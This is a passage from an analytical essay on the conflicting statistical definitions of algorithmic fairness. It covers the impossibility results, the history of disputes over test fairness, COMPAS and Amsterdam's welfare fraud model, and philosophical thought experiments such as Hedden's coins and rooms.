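A lending example illustrates who gains and who loses from the adjustment. Reich and Vijaykumar used survey data to predict whether people would keep up with their rent, mortgage and utility bills, for a lender that approves only applicants with scores above about 0.9. Using every available feature, the most accurate score led to approval for 79.5% of creditworthy applicants with higher education and 66.1% of those without it. The adjusted score brought both figures to 72.7% and raised the lender's loss by about 3%. Deleting sensitive features from the data, a common precaution, led to lower approval rates for both groups (60.3% and 51.8%) and a higher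 loss for the lender.

Better data therefore helps to reconcile the criteria. Than (2026) argues in *No-Free-Fairness* that this help is limited because small groups supply few examples, so a learner may serve them badly even when a perfectly accurate and fair rule exists. However, the limit Than proves for such cases is weak. In the worst case, the expected ratio between the two groups' error costs is at least 1/4. Equal costs would give a ratio of 1, so the bound does not rule out equality. This difficulty comes from learning from samples and would arise even with only one criterion.

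### Weaker forms of calibration

Nielsen and Stewart keep both balance conditions and weaken calibration. Their replacement, Spanning, requires only that each group's base rate lie between the lowest and highest scores in the group. If 40% of a group reoffend and nobody in it scores below 0.5, the predictor violates Spanning by overestimating the group's risk.

In their simplest example, two groups have three members each. Every positive scores 2/3 and every negative scores 1/3, but the first group has one positive and the second has two. Both balance conditions hold, and the base rates of 1/3 and 2/3 lie within the range of the scores. The example offers limited encouragement because the score separates positives from negatives without error, so relabelling its two values would make it perfect. In another of their examples, the predictor misses half the positives in each group but never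 flags a negative.

More ordinary predictors can also satisfy Spanning. If a flag counts as a score of 1 and no flag as 0, Spanning holds whenever the predictor flags some but not all members of each group. Nielsen and Stewart accept that Spanning is weak and don't offer it as sufficient for fairness. In response to the worry that designers could satisfy it by handing out a few zeros and ones, they argue that nobody can guarantee balance this way without knowing the outcomes in advance. They are right about exact equality in small groups, but in large groups a designer who assigned scores by tossing a coin for each person would satisfy Spanning and come very close to balance.

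Base Rate Tracking, a stronger condition than Spanning, requires the difference between a group's average score and its base rate to be the same in every group. Nielsen and Stewart report a 2024 proof by Stewart, Eva and colleagues that this condition still conflicts with the balance conditions. Under balance, as before, the groups' average scores differ by the gap in base rates times (y − x). Base Rate Tracking requires them to differ by the whole gap, so y − x must be 1, which requires perfect prediction.

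So one small part of calibration is enough to cause the conflict, the requirement that average scores differ by as much as base rates do. Spanning avoids the conflict by dropping this requirement, but it also drops what made calibration attractive, since under Spanning a score of 0.7 may correspond to almost any chance of being positive. Nielsen and Stewart point out that Spanning still resembles calibration in one way, because a predictor that satisfied either condition for every possible grouping of people, including groups of one, would have to be perfect. This is not true of sufficiency, which even a predictor that gave every reoffender a 0 and everyone else a 1 would satisfy. But the resemblance appears only at a limit that no real predictor reaches. Anyone who thinks fairness requires calibration will regard a predictor that meets Spanning and balance as unfair.

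### Tolerating small gaps

Designers could also accept criteria that hold only approximately. With flags, this helps more than one might expect, because the designer can spread the mismatch over several quantities. The first pair of columns below repeats the earlier predictor, with equal PPVs and equal false negative rates. In the other columns, each of those two quantities may differ by five points between the groups, and Chouldechova's identity then determines the false positive rates. The base rates are 51% and 39% throughout.

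| | Exact, group a | Exact, group b | Five-point tolerance, a | Five-point tolerance, b | Better predictor, a | Better predictor, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 60% | 60% | 62.5% | 57.5% | 75% | 70% |
| False negative rate | 35% | 35% | 37.5% | 32.5% | 40% | 35% |
| False positive rate | **45%** | **28%** | **39%** | **32%** | **21%** | **18%** |

The gap in false positive rates falls from 17 points to 7, and a better predictor keeps all three gaps within 5 points. The theorems don't rule out such a predictor, but whether a designer can build it depends on the data.

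For demographic parity and equalized odds, Matsui Smola and Smola give an exact limit. The gap in the share flagged plus the larger of the two gaps in error rates must be at least the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). With a 12-point gap in base rates and a fairly good flag, for which TPR − FPR is 0.5, the total must be at least 6 points. A regulator who allowed 5 points on each measure could approve such a flag. One who allowed only 1 point on each would limit TPR − FPR to about 0.17, which is little better than flagging people at random.

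They also computed the best available rules on three datasets, including COMPAS. With exactly equal error rates, the group whose outcomes were harder to predict still got a flag as informative as any cut-off on the score could make it. The flag was less informative than it could have been only for the group that was easier to predict. The method of Pleiss and colleagues also achieves equality by serving one group less well than is possible.

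Tolerating small gaps makes the choice between fairness criteria less urgent but doesn't settle it, because someone still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable on each measure. It also affects what we can infer about the word "fairness". If ordinary decisions mostly satisfied every criterion closely enough that nobody minded the gaps, speakers would have had little reason to settle on one criterion.

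### When people respond to the rule

The remaining proposals change the base rates. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, people decide whether to comply with a requirement, such as a tax rule, knowing that a predictor will judge them. A positive is someone who complies, and a flag is a favourable decision. The stakes, r, are the value of a favourable decision. Complying raises a person's chance of a favourable decision from FPR to TPR, so people comply if their private cost is at most r × (TPR − FPR). An institution can therefore equalise the error rates and then adjust the stakes in each group until the same share of each group complies.

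In one of the paper's examples, costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in the first group and on 1 in the second. If TPR − FPR is 0.5 and the stakes are 2 for everyone, complying is worth 1, so 84% of the first group comply but only 50% of the second. To reach 84% in the second group, the institution has to raise that group's stakes to 4. Equal error rates and predictive parity then both hold, but the same decision is worth twice as much to the second group's members as to the first's.

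This trade-off is unavoidable whenever one group's costs are higher throughout, as they are here. If neither group's costs are higher throughout, some common level of stakes will equalise compliance, but that level may be negative, which discourages people in both groups from complying. Equal stakes can equalise compliance without discouraging anyone only if there is a cost level, zero or higher, below which the same share of each group falls. The model applies only to behaviour that people can still change, which excludes medical conditions and past offences.

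Unequal stakes have precedents, such as fines that rise with income. But a court that attached heavier penalties to the same flag for one racial group would hardly seem fairer just because its error rates and PPVs matched. The principle that the same decision should have the same consequences for everyone expresses fairness at least as well as equalized odds does. Unequal stakes therefore resolve one conflict between plausible demands but often create another.

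### Reducing the inequality behind the base rates

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) objects to the usual approach of examining a single decision in isolation from what comes before and after it, which Green calls formal algorithmic fairness. For example, a college that admits students strictly by grades and test scores treats equally qualified applicants alike but reproduces the racial inequality in schooling behind those grades. Green's alternative, substantive algorithmic fairness, draws on legal and philosophical work that takes social hierarchy to be the central problem of inequality. It recommends reducing both the social disparities that feed into a decision and the harm to people whom the decision goes against.

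Reducing the disparities narrows the gap in base rates, and the smallest possible violation shrinks in proportion. With the earlier weak score, a 12-point gap forced a difference between the groups of at least 9.8 points among positives or among negatives, while a 6-point gap would force a difference of at least 4.9. Reducing the harm leaves these numbers unchanged but makes them matter less. Under the earlier sentencing policy, cutting the maximum penalty from twelve months to one would shrink the gap in average jail time between the groups' non-reoffenders from about two months to about five days.

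Green is right that the impossibility depends on base rates that people can change, although changing them may take decades. Even if no court can meet a demand of fairness this year, that demand can still be a reason to change the conditions that make it impossible to meet. People who hold the dilemma reading can accept this argument, because they think an unmet demand of fairness keeps its force. But a judge deciding tomorrow whether to release or detain a defendant has to work with current base rates, so the conflict remains for that decision.

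If base rates were equal, the criteria would no longer have to conflict, but they would still be different conditions. As an earlier example showed, a calibrated score could still give positives a much higher average in one group than in the other. Someone who identifies fairness with calibration would call that score fair, while someone who identifies it with balance would not. A designer could satisfy both of them by discarding some information.

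The idea of hierarchy is the part of Green's proposal that could unite the concept of fairness, if any part can. It might explain why a gap in false positive rates matters for Black defendants but not for weather forecasts in a rainy town, since only the first can help keep one group beneath another. The criteria would then be signs of a single wrong, as on the indicator reading. But this account would have trouble explaining some complaints. If a designer replaced a person's score at random to equalise an average, that person could reasonably call this unfair even if no hierarchy existed between the groups.

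## The record of disputes over real tests and risk scores

The first premise of the argument, that several criteria each have a good claim to the word "fairness", depends on how people use the word. People who design tests, sell risk scores or run welfare offices have sometimes had to give a formula for fairness, and they left a record of what they chose and why. Everyday remarks are seldom as helpful, because nobody asks the speaker for a formula. The record is only observational, though. Many of these people had a stake in the answer, and later groups may have copied earlier ones.

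### Fair tests in the United States, 1966 to 1976

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed racial discrimination by larger employers and by public bodies that receive federal money, and critics soon asked whether hiring and admission tests complied. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces the definitions of fairness that researchers proposed over the next decade. Here, a positive is someone who would succeed at college or in the job, and a flag is an offer of a place.

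T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service defined test bias using a regression line, which gives the average outcome to expect at each test score. A test is biased, on her definition, if a single line used for everyone consistently predicts outcomes that are too high or too low for some group. She compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported schools and found little evidence of bias. Later and larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, which is bias in their favour by her definition.

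Thorndike objected in 1971 that a fair use of a test should give each group places in proportion to the number of its members likely to succeed. If 40% of one group and 20% of another would succeed, a college that admits 20% of the first should admit 10% of the second. A test that meets Cleary's condition will usually fail Thorndike's if the college uses the same cut-off score for both groups. Other researchers soon proposed further definitions of fairness.

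| Proposed by | What must hold for every group | Modern counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary, 1966–68 | One regression line predicts outcomes without consistent error | Roughly, sufficiency |
| Thorndike, 1971 | Same ratio of people selected to people who would succeed | None in common use |
| Cole, 1973 | Same true positive rate | Half of equalized odds |
| Linn, 1973 | Same share of successes among those selected | Predictive parity |
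| Petersen and Novick, 1976 | Same true positive and true negative rates | Equalized odds |
| Petersen and Novick, 1976 | Same share of successes among those selected, and among those rejected | Sufficiency, for flags |

A test that meets any two of the conditions from Thorndike, Cole and Linn also meets the third, even if base rates differ, because Thorndike's ratio is the true positive rate divided by the PPV. The earlier predictor, with a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups, meets all three and flags 108 people for every 100 positives in each group. The conflict appears only when the false positive rates must also match.

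### Darlington's four definitions

In 1971 Darlington restated the rival definitions of fairness in terms of correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. Once we know how group and test each correlate with outcome, each definition determines what the correlation between group and test must be.

Suppose group membership correlates with the outcome at 0.2, and test scores correlate with the outcome at 0.5. If the two groups are the same size, a correlation of 0.2 means their average outcomes differ by 0.4 standard deviations. How far apart may their average test scores be?

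Darlington's first definition follows Cleary in requiring that, among people with the same score, group membership should not help predict the outcome. A person who scores one standard deviation higher can expect an outcome only half a standard deviation better, so a gap of 0.8 standard deviations in scores is needed to account for a gap of 0.4 in outcomes. The correlation between group and test is then the group-outcome correlation divided by the test-outcome correlation, or 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4.

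Conversely, the third definition requires that group membership make no difference to the score among people with the same outcome. People whose outcomes are one standard deviation better score half a standard deviation higher on average, so a gap of 0.4 standard deviations in outcomes justifies a gap of only 0.2 in scores, which is a correlation of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 between group and score. The second definition, Thorndike's, requires the two gaps to be equal. The fourth, which Darlington mentioned only briefly, allows no gap in scores.

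| Definition | Modern counterpart | Fair correlation of group and test if test and outcome correlate at 0.5 | At 0.8 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sufficiency | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Thorndike's ratio | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Separation | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 4 | Demographic parity | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hutchinson and Mitchell note that the matches with modern criteria are exact only if the variables have a joint normal distribution. Even so, the first three definitions agree only when the test predicts perfectly or when group and outcome are uncorrelated. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions 45 years later.

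As a test gets less accurate, the first definition allows it to separate the groups further, while the third requires it to separate them less. If test and outcome correlated at only 0.15, the first definition would require a correlation of 1.33 between group and test, which is impossible, so no test that weak could meet it. Thorndike's definition gives 0.2, the geometric mean of the 0.4 and 0.1 that the first and third give. Darlington recognised it as a compromise and warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody."

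### How the testing debate ended

In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted a whole issue to fairness. After that, according to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research on formal definitions seems to have stopped. Several participants had already concluded that choosing between definitions meant choosing between values. Darlington proposed that an institution should state how much it valued admitting members of a disadvantaged group and add that amount to those applicants' predicted results. Petersen and Novick preferred to maximise expected utility, counting equal opportunity among the benefits. In 2001 Cole wrote that the research had produced "no broad technical solutions to the issues involved in fairness", and that the profession and the public often disagreed about what was fair.

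By 1971, researchers had four formulas for fairness and a proof that they conflict, yet they kept arguing for at least five more years about how colleges ought to select students. If they had merely meant different things by "fair", the dispute should have faded once they wrote the formulas down, so it wasn't only about a word. This doesn't refute the several-concepts reading, because people with different concepts can also disagree about what to do, but that reading lacks the evidence that would have supported it best.

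The disagreement was partly about what was being judged. Cleary and Darlington judged the test, while Thorndike, Cole and Linn judged a college's use of it. Someone can call a test fair and its use unfair without changing what "fair" means. But this explains only some of the conflict, because Darlington's first and third definitions both apply to the test itself.

Institutions adopted conditions of all three kinds. Chouldechova reports that calibration became an accepted standard in educational and psychological testing, where a calibrated test counts as free of "predictive bias". From 1979 onwards, test designers adopted a different condition for individual questions. A question is unbiased if people of equal ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever their group. Like separation, this condition compares the performance of people with equal ability, whereas calibration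 compares the outcomes of people with equal scores. In 1981 the US Employment Service began ranking each job applicant only against others of the same ethnic group, which gives every group the same distribution of scores and therefore satisfies demographic parity. Congress banned the practice in 1991.

### COMPAS

The dispute over COMPAS repeated much of this. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 who were awaiting trial, and matched them with county criminal records by name and date of birth. The reporters counted anyone arrested again within two years as a reoffender, excluding traffic tickets and other minor matters. Their analysis of errors covered 7,214 people and treated any score above "low" as a flag. The table gives the results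 for the 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants in that group, and its last row is calculated from ProPublica's counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |
| People flagged per 100 reoffenders | 114 | 88 |

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a mistake in assembling the data raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake had little effect on the error rates. But the true PPVs must be lower than those in the table, because when the base rate is lower and the error rates are the same, a smaller share of the people flagged reoffend.

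Northpointe answered that its scores were equally accurate for both races and satisfied predictive parity. It argued that unequal error rates naturally resulted from applying an unbiased rule to groups with different distributions of scores. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reanalysed 5,278 of the defendants. Police rearrested 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants with low scores, 53% and 56% of those with medium scores, and 73% and 75% of those with high scores. Once they took the score into account, race added nothing statistically significant to the prediction. They took this test for bias, which is essentially Cleary's criterion, from the professional *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, and criticised ProPublica for ignoring it.

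Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had lumped medium scores together with high ones. Counting only high scores as flags lowers the false positive rates to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but it raises the ratio between them from about two to nearly three. Chouldechova reanalysed the records of the same 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants and found that error rates differed between the groups at cut-offs across the whole range. The scores were roughly calibrated, and predictive parity held approximately for any cut-off of 4 or more, so Chouldechova's identity makes some imbalance in error rates unavoidable.

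ProPublica and its critics also repeated an earlier dispute over Darlington's third definition, which compares the scores of people with the same outcome. ProPublica had fitted a model that predicts a defendant's score from race while holding later reoffending, age, sex and criminal history constant, and concluded that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. Flores and colleagues saw no logic in predicting a score from something that happens after it, and suggested that ProPublica had reversed its variables. Hunter and Schmidt had made a similar objection when Darlington justified his definition by arguing that ability affects test scores. They replied that college grades, which come later, cannot affect an entrance exam. This objection counts against reading ProPublica's model causally, but a defendant who did not reoffend can still ask why his score was higher than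 those of others who also did not.

In their published reply, ProPublica's reporters accepted that about 60% of flagged defendants of each race had reoffended, but they stood by their conclusion. They added that COMPAS had flagged 59% of Black defendants, although 51% reoffended, and 35% of white defendants, although 39% reoffended. This new comparison used Thorndike's ratio, though the reporters did not mention him.

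The same reply states that 45% of "black, higher risk defendants were misclassified", compared with 23% of white ones. Those figures are the shares of non-reoffenders who were rated higher risk. Of the defendants whom COMPAS rated higher risk, 37% of the Black defendants and 41% of the white ones were misclassified, so the sentence as written gets the direction of the gap wrong. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* makes a similar error in claiming that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. ProPublica's own PPVs are 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants. The claim relies on a likelihood ratio, which measures how much a higher score raises the odds of reoffending, and those odds start lower for white defendants.

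These slips may be evidence about how people handle fractions more than about the meaning of fairness, because people mix up fractions like these on every subject. Otherwise, the slips might suggest that the reporters had one concern, errors that fall on the wrong people, and were careless about which fraction expressed it. The reason is that people seldom confuse two senses of an ambiguous word while arguing about the difference between them.

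### Amsterdam's welfare model

The theorems and criteria had already been published when Amsterdam designed Smart Check, a program for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The designers trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It scored applicants on 15 characteristics, which did not include gender, nationality or age. A positive here is an application that warrants investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version under four definitions of fairness.

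| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged people wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model looks harder on Dutch applicants by the measure in the third row, and harder on everyone else by the other three. The city chose the fourth measure, which it called the false positive share. Investigators could demand bank statements and visit people at home, and officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They rejected the third measure because they thought it had more to do with the efficiency of the predictions than with the effect on vulnerable groups.

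The false positive share divides wrong flags by everyone in the group, while the false positive rate divides them only by those who did not warrant investigation. The figures imply that about 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in these data warranted investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of each group, as the city's criterion would allow, the false positive rate would still be higher for non-Dutch applicants, at about 35% compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. Under the first model, the false positive share was about 30% higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch applicants, and the false positive rate was about 70% higher.

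To remove the disparity, the designers reweighted the training data. Among non-Western applicants, they gave less weight to past cases that had warranted investigation and more weight to those that had not, and they did the reverse for Western applicants. The two groups' false positive shares were then almost equal. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and full-time parents, whom the first model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared even worse under the reweighted one. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps together, as the earlier table of five-point tolerances showed, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in describing trade-offs between definitions as mathematically guaranteed.

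The city had settled on a definition of fairness, but the reweighted model did not meet it with new applicants. In the pilot, on nearly 1,600 real applications in the summer of 2023, the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, and its flags were hardly more reliable than those of the caseworkers it was meant to improve on. The city cancelled the project that November. According to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* republished by the Pulitzer Center, the city went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

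The strongest objections applied whichever definition of fairness the city chose. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes welfare recipients, told the city in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could treat migrants equally overall and still disadvantage migrant women, or migrant women in certain postal codes. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of tests can remove this problem. De Zwart also doubted that a city may judge people by predictions based on other people's past behaviour. In 1969 the Association of Black Psychologists had likewise called for a moratorium on standardised tests rather than a better formula.

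We would expect complaints like these on the indicator reading. But a policy can be objectionable without being unfair, for example because it invades privacy or costs more than it saves. The council's complaint that the algorithm was disproportionate could be of this kind.

### Why the same criteria keep returning

Darlington's 1971 list included sufficiency, separation and demographic parity, and computer scientists arrived at all three again in the 2010s. This agreement may seem like evidence that they are real components of fairness.

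The groups in these disputes did not arrive at their fairness criteria fully independently. Flores and colleagues took their criterion from the testing profession. ProPublica followed a 2006 study in which a Salvation Army researcher had compared another risk score's error rates by race in the same way. Amsterdam worked from the academic literature. The computer scientists have the strongest claim to independent discovery because, according to Hutchinson and Mitchell, modern researchers had largely overlooked the earlier work.

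Even a fully independent rediscovery of these criteria would be explained by how few options there were. Everyone in these disputes started with a group, a prediction and an outcome. There are only four ways for group membership to be unrelated to the prediction or the outcome, either overall or among people with the same value of the other variable. One is for the outcome to be unrelated to group overall, which means equal base rates, and no test designer can bring that about. The other three are demographic parity, separation and sufficiency. Anyone who looks for conditions of this form will find exactly these three, whatever fairness is.

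The two-by-two table is nearly as restrictive. It yields only about ten proportions that anyone is likely to compare across groups, excluding the base rate and counting a rate and its complement as one. These are the share flagged, the share of predictions that are right, the two error rates, the share of positives among flagged and among unflagged people, and each of the four cells as a share of the whole group. Doctors use several of these to evaluate diagnostic tests, without considering fairness. Amsterdam's criterion, which was missing from the 1970s list, is one of the ten.

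So the list's recurrence is weak evidence about fairness. A criterion's place on the list also doesn't mean that anyone proposed it as the meaning of "fairness". Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that Darlington, Linn, and Petersen and Novick defined criteria to explore the possibilities, not to recommend them. Finding out whether the recurrence reflects something about fairness or is an effect of the table would require asking people who have never seen the table, as some surveys do.

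The table also can't explain which criteria people defended or why, and their choices and reasons are better evidence for the first premise. Cleary, Northpointe, and Flores and colleagues all wanted a score to predict equally well for everyone who receives it. Cole wanted people who would succeed to have the same chance of selection in every group, and ProPublica wanted people who would not reoffend to have the same chance of being labeled high risk in every group. Both concerns persisted for half a century, although each side knew the other's arguments. This is evidence against any reading of fairness as a single criterion that treats the rival concern as a simple confusion.

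These disputes involve more fairness formulas than reasons for using them. ProPublica and Amsterdam were both worried about harm to people who had done nothing wrong, but ProPublica compared false positive rates and Amsterdam compared false positive shares, which conflict whenever base rates differ. It would be odd to conclude that they used "fair" in different senses. If the word does have several meanings, they probably correspond to the different reasons and number two or three at most.

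Each party's role explains some of the pattern. Cleary worked for a test maker and Northpointe sold its scores, while ProPublica wrote from the point of view of defendants. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. But a buyer and a seller can disagree about a fair price while sharing one concept of it. Amsterdam would have used the flags itself, yet it chose to measure the harm to people wrongly flagged. Officials who can take up the complaint of the people they judge seem to share a concept of fairness with them, as the dilemma reading holds, though a speaker can also know both senses of a word.

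## Thought experiments about which criterion fairness requires

People gave reasons for both calibration and equal error rates for half a century, but that doesn't show that both sets of reasons were good. To find out, some philosophers have invented cases so simple that everyone should agree on whether they are fair, then checked which criteria the cases violate. The best-known case is Hedden's.

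### People, coins and rooms

Each person in a population receives a coin at random and then goes at random into room A or room B. The coins have different biases, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads, so those people are the positives. Hedden's predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads for everyone above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method can be expected to predict as well.

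Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate. In room A, 9 of the 12 flagged people and 1 of the 8 others get heads. In room B, 6 of the 10 flagged people and 4 of the 10 others do, so each room has 10 positives among 20 people.

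| What a criterion requires to be equal | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of positives | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of negatives | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Share of flagged people who are positive | 75% | 60% |
| Share of unflagged people who are negative | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
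| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share flagged | 60% | 50% |
| People flagged per positive | 1.2 | 1.0 |

All ten comparisons fail. The base rates are equal, so the failures don't come from the difference in base rates that the theorems depend on. Of the eleven criteria on Hedden's list, only calibration within groups holds.

A necessary condition of fairness has to hold in every fair case, so a single fair case that violates a condition, even an unrealistic one, shows that the condition isn't necessary. Hedden also makes a stronger claim, that the predictor is perfectly fair, not merely fair on balance. If so, violating these criteria doesn't count even slightly towards unfairness. This claim threatens the dilemma reading, on which an unmet demand of fairness always leaves somebody with a complaint. If nobody in room B has a complaint, the ten criteria were never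 part of the concept, and "fairness" only seemed to have several meanings because people had mistaken other things for its requirements.

Hedden's argument also works if he replaces the coins with real behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, and with people whose circumstances may be the product of injustice. If a perfectly calibrated predictor scores these people and someone then assigns them at random to two rooms, the ten criteria can fail again. The way people became poor may be very unfair, but no one was treated unfairly because of being in room B.

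The case does not test calibration, though, because the score is the chance of heads, so no arrangement of people could make it miscalibrated. Hedden acknowledges that calibration is just "the only one left standing" among the criteria. He argues for it separately, on the familiar ground that a score should be equally good evidence about members of every group. It seems to him that relying on a score that isn't would mean treating people differently because of their group.

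### Clear cases and close calls

The error rates differ because room A contains mostly clear cases and room B mostly close calls. Suppose 100 more people enter room B, all with coins that never land heads. The predictor correctly gives each of them a score of 0. The room's false positive rate falls from 4 in 10 to 4 in 110, or less than 4%, although the predictor still wrongly flags the same four people.

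This is the problem of infra-marginality. An error rate depends on everyone in a group, including clear cases far from the cut-off. Hedden traces the point to a 2002 article by Ian Ayres on racial disparities in policing. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel later brought it into the debate about algorithms, arguing that a fair predictor treats marginal cases alike, so that the least suspicious Black person and the least suspicious white person it flags are exactly as suspicious as each other. The coin predictor meets this condition because it uses the same cut-off for both rooms.

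Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, reaches a similar conclusion about false positive rates by considering decisions based on predictions. Any procedure for making such decisions exposes people to the risk of a mistake, and Long holds that a fair one gives their interests the right weight when it sets the cut-off. He imagines a caving trip that is dangerous for anyone over six feet tall. The organisers know people's stride lengths but not their heights, and a man and a woman with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. They exclude everyone with a stride of 160 or more. Among people short enough to go, this wrongly excludes 20 of 100 women (20%) and 40 of 80 men (50%) in his example. To equalise these rates, the organisers would have to exclude some women while taking men who were just as likely to be too tall.

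Contrary to what Long says, a calibrated predictor with a single cut-off does not always give the group with the higher base rate the higher false positive rate. If four more people with 0.75 coins join room A, and three of them get heads, the room's base rate rises to 54% and its false positive rate to 36%. Room B has a lower base rate, 50%, but a higher false positive rate, 40%. Long's rule does hold when the groups' risks are spread out in similar ways, as in the caving example.

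Long's moral point holds despite this correction. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu 2024) describes Long as accepting that a defendant whom a court wrongly detains can complain about the error. But Long denies that the defendant can cite his group's false positive rate as proof that he faced a greater risk because of his race. Long is right, because the 100 extra people in room B cut the room's rate by nine-tenths without making anyone else safer. The rate therefore can't have measured the risk that any particular person faced.

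### Whether people are like coins

Hertweck, Viganò, Heitz and Loi reply that the coin predictor differs morally from nearly every predictor in use. It uses facts about each person's own coins, whereas a court or a lender judges people by how others like them have behaved. Fairness might require equal error rates when a predictor relies on other people's behaviour, even if it doesn't require them otherwise.

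Fleisher answers with a modified coin case. In this version, a factory makes coins in runs, every coin in a run has the same bias, and the labels are based on how earlier coins in the run landed. The predictor therefore judges each person by other people's results. It also helps distribute a scarce and important good that society has decided to hand out by lottery. The gap in error rates still looks harmless, so reliance on other people's data can't be enough to make equal error rates a requirement.

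Coins still differ from people in ways this repair doesn't address. Nobody is to blame for the difference between the rooms. Hedden himself points out that being in a room has no history of oppression behind it and doesn't influence how a coin lands, while race and gender affect both how people behave and what the records show about them.

The example can be changed so that somebody is to blame. Suppose each room has the same mix of coins, 12 with a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 with a 0.125 chance. The labeller tests every coin in room A. In room B, out of laziness, he sorts the coins roughly into two batches of ten and labels each coin with its batch's average chance of heads. If the first batch contains eight of the 0.75 coins and the second contains four, the labels are 0.625 and 0.375. These labels are calibrated, but the expected false positive rate is 37.5% in room B and 30% in room A,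 and the expected false negative rate is 37.5% in room B and 10% in room A.

People in room B now have a legitimate complaint. Hedden can agree that they are treated unfairly because of their room, since the room explains why their labels are worse. Calibration doesn't detect this problem and the error rates do, but the gaps in error rates are much like those in the original case, where they revealed no unfairness. So Hertweck and her co-authors seem right that the origin of a prediction matters morally. But it doesn't follow that error rates must be equal whenever predictions concern people, because the wrong here is the labeller's carelessness, and the gap is a symptom of it.

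### What a score means for one person

The usual argument for calibration is that it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups. A predictor can be calibrated by race without being calibrated by sex, and it can be calibrated for every possible group only if it is perfect, because one could define a group of exactly the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong.

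In Hu's example, a predictor gives a score of 8 to eight kinds of people, with equal numbers of each kind. The table shows what share of each kind turn out positive.

| People with a score of 8 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Each row averages 80%, so the score is calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age together. But the men average 92.5% and the women 67.5%. Emily is a white woman aged 20 with a score of 8. Her chance of being positive is 80% if we judge her as a white person or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if we judge her as a woman, and 70% if we take all three facts into account. To know what her score means, we first have to know which group to judge her by. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Someone who could solve it for every person would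 look up the right figure for each of them and would not need calibration.

A defender might claim only that scores mean the same thing on average for each race, but Hu calls this cold comfort to the people being scored, because nobody is an average member of a group. Computer scientists have developed methods for calibrating scores within many overlapping groups, but the same problem remains for any group not included.

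This refutes the idea that calibration by race guarantees a common meaning. It doesn't refute Hedden's claim that calibration is necessary, because a necessary condition need not be sufficient. If an 8 meant 80% for white defendants and 60% for Black ones, a judge who read every 8 as 80% would overestimate the risk from Black defendants, however many other groups they belonged to.

Every imperfect predictor is miscalibrated for some group, so anyone who requires calibration has to specify the groups. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, limit the question to socially salient groups such as sexes and ethnicities, and exclude groups such as people with even house numbers. That seems sensible, but we can't determine from statistics alone which groups are salient. Defenders of equalized odds have to make the same choice. So even if calibration is the only statistical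 requirement of fairness, we first have to make a moral judgement about which groups matter. The need for this judgement is easy to miss in Hedden's case, because each person has only a coin and a room, and the coin's label gives their exact chance.

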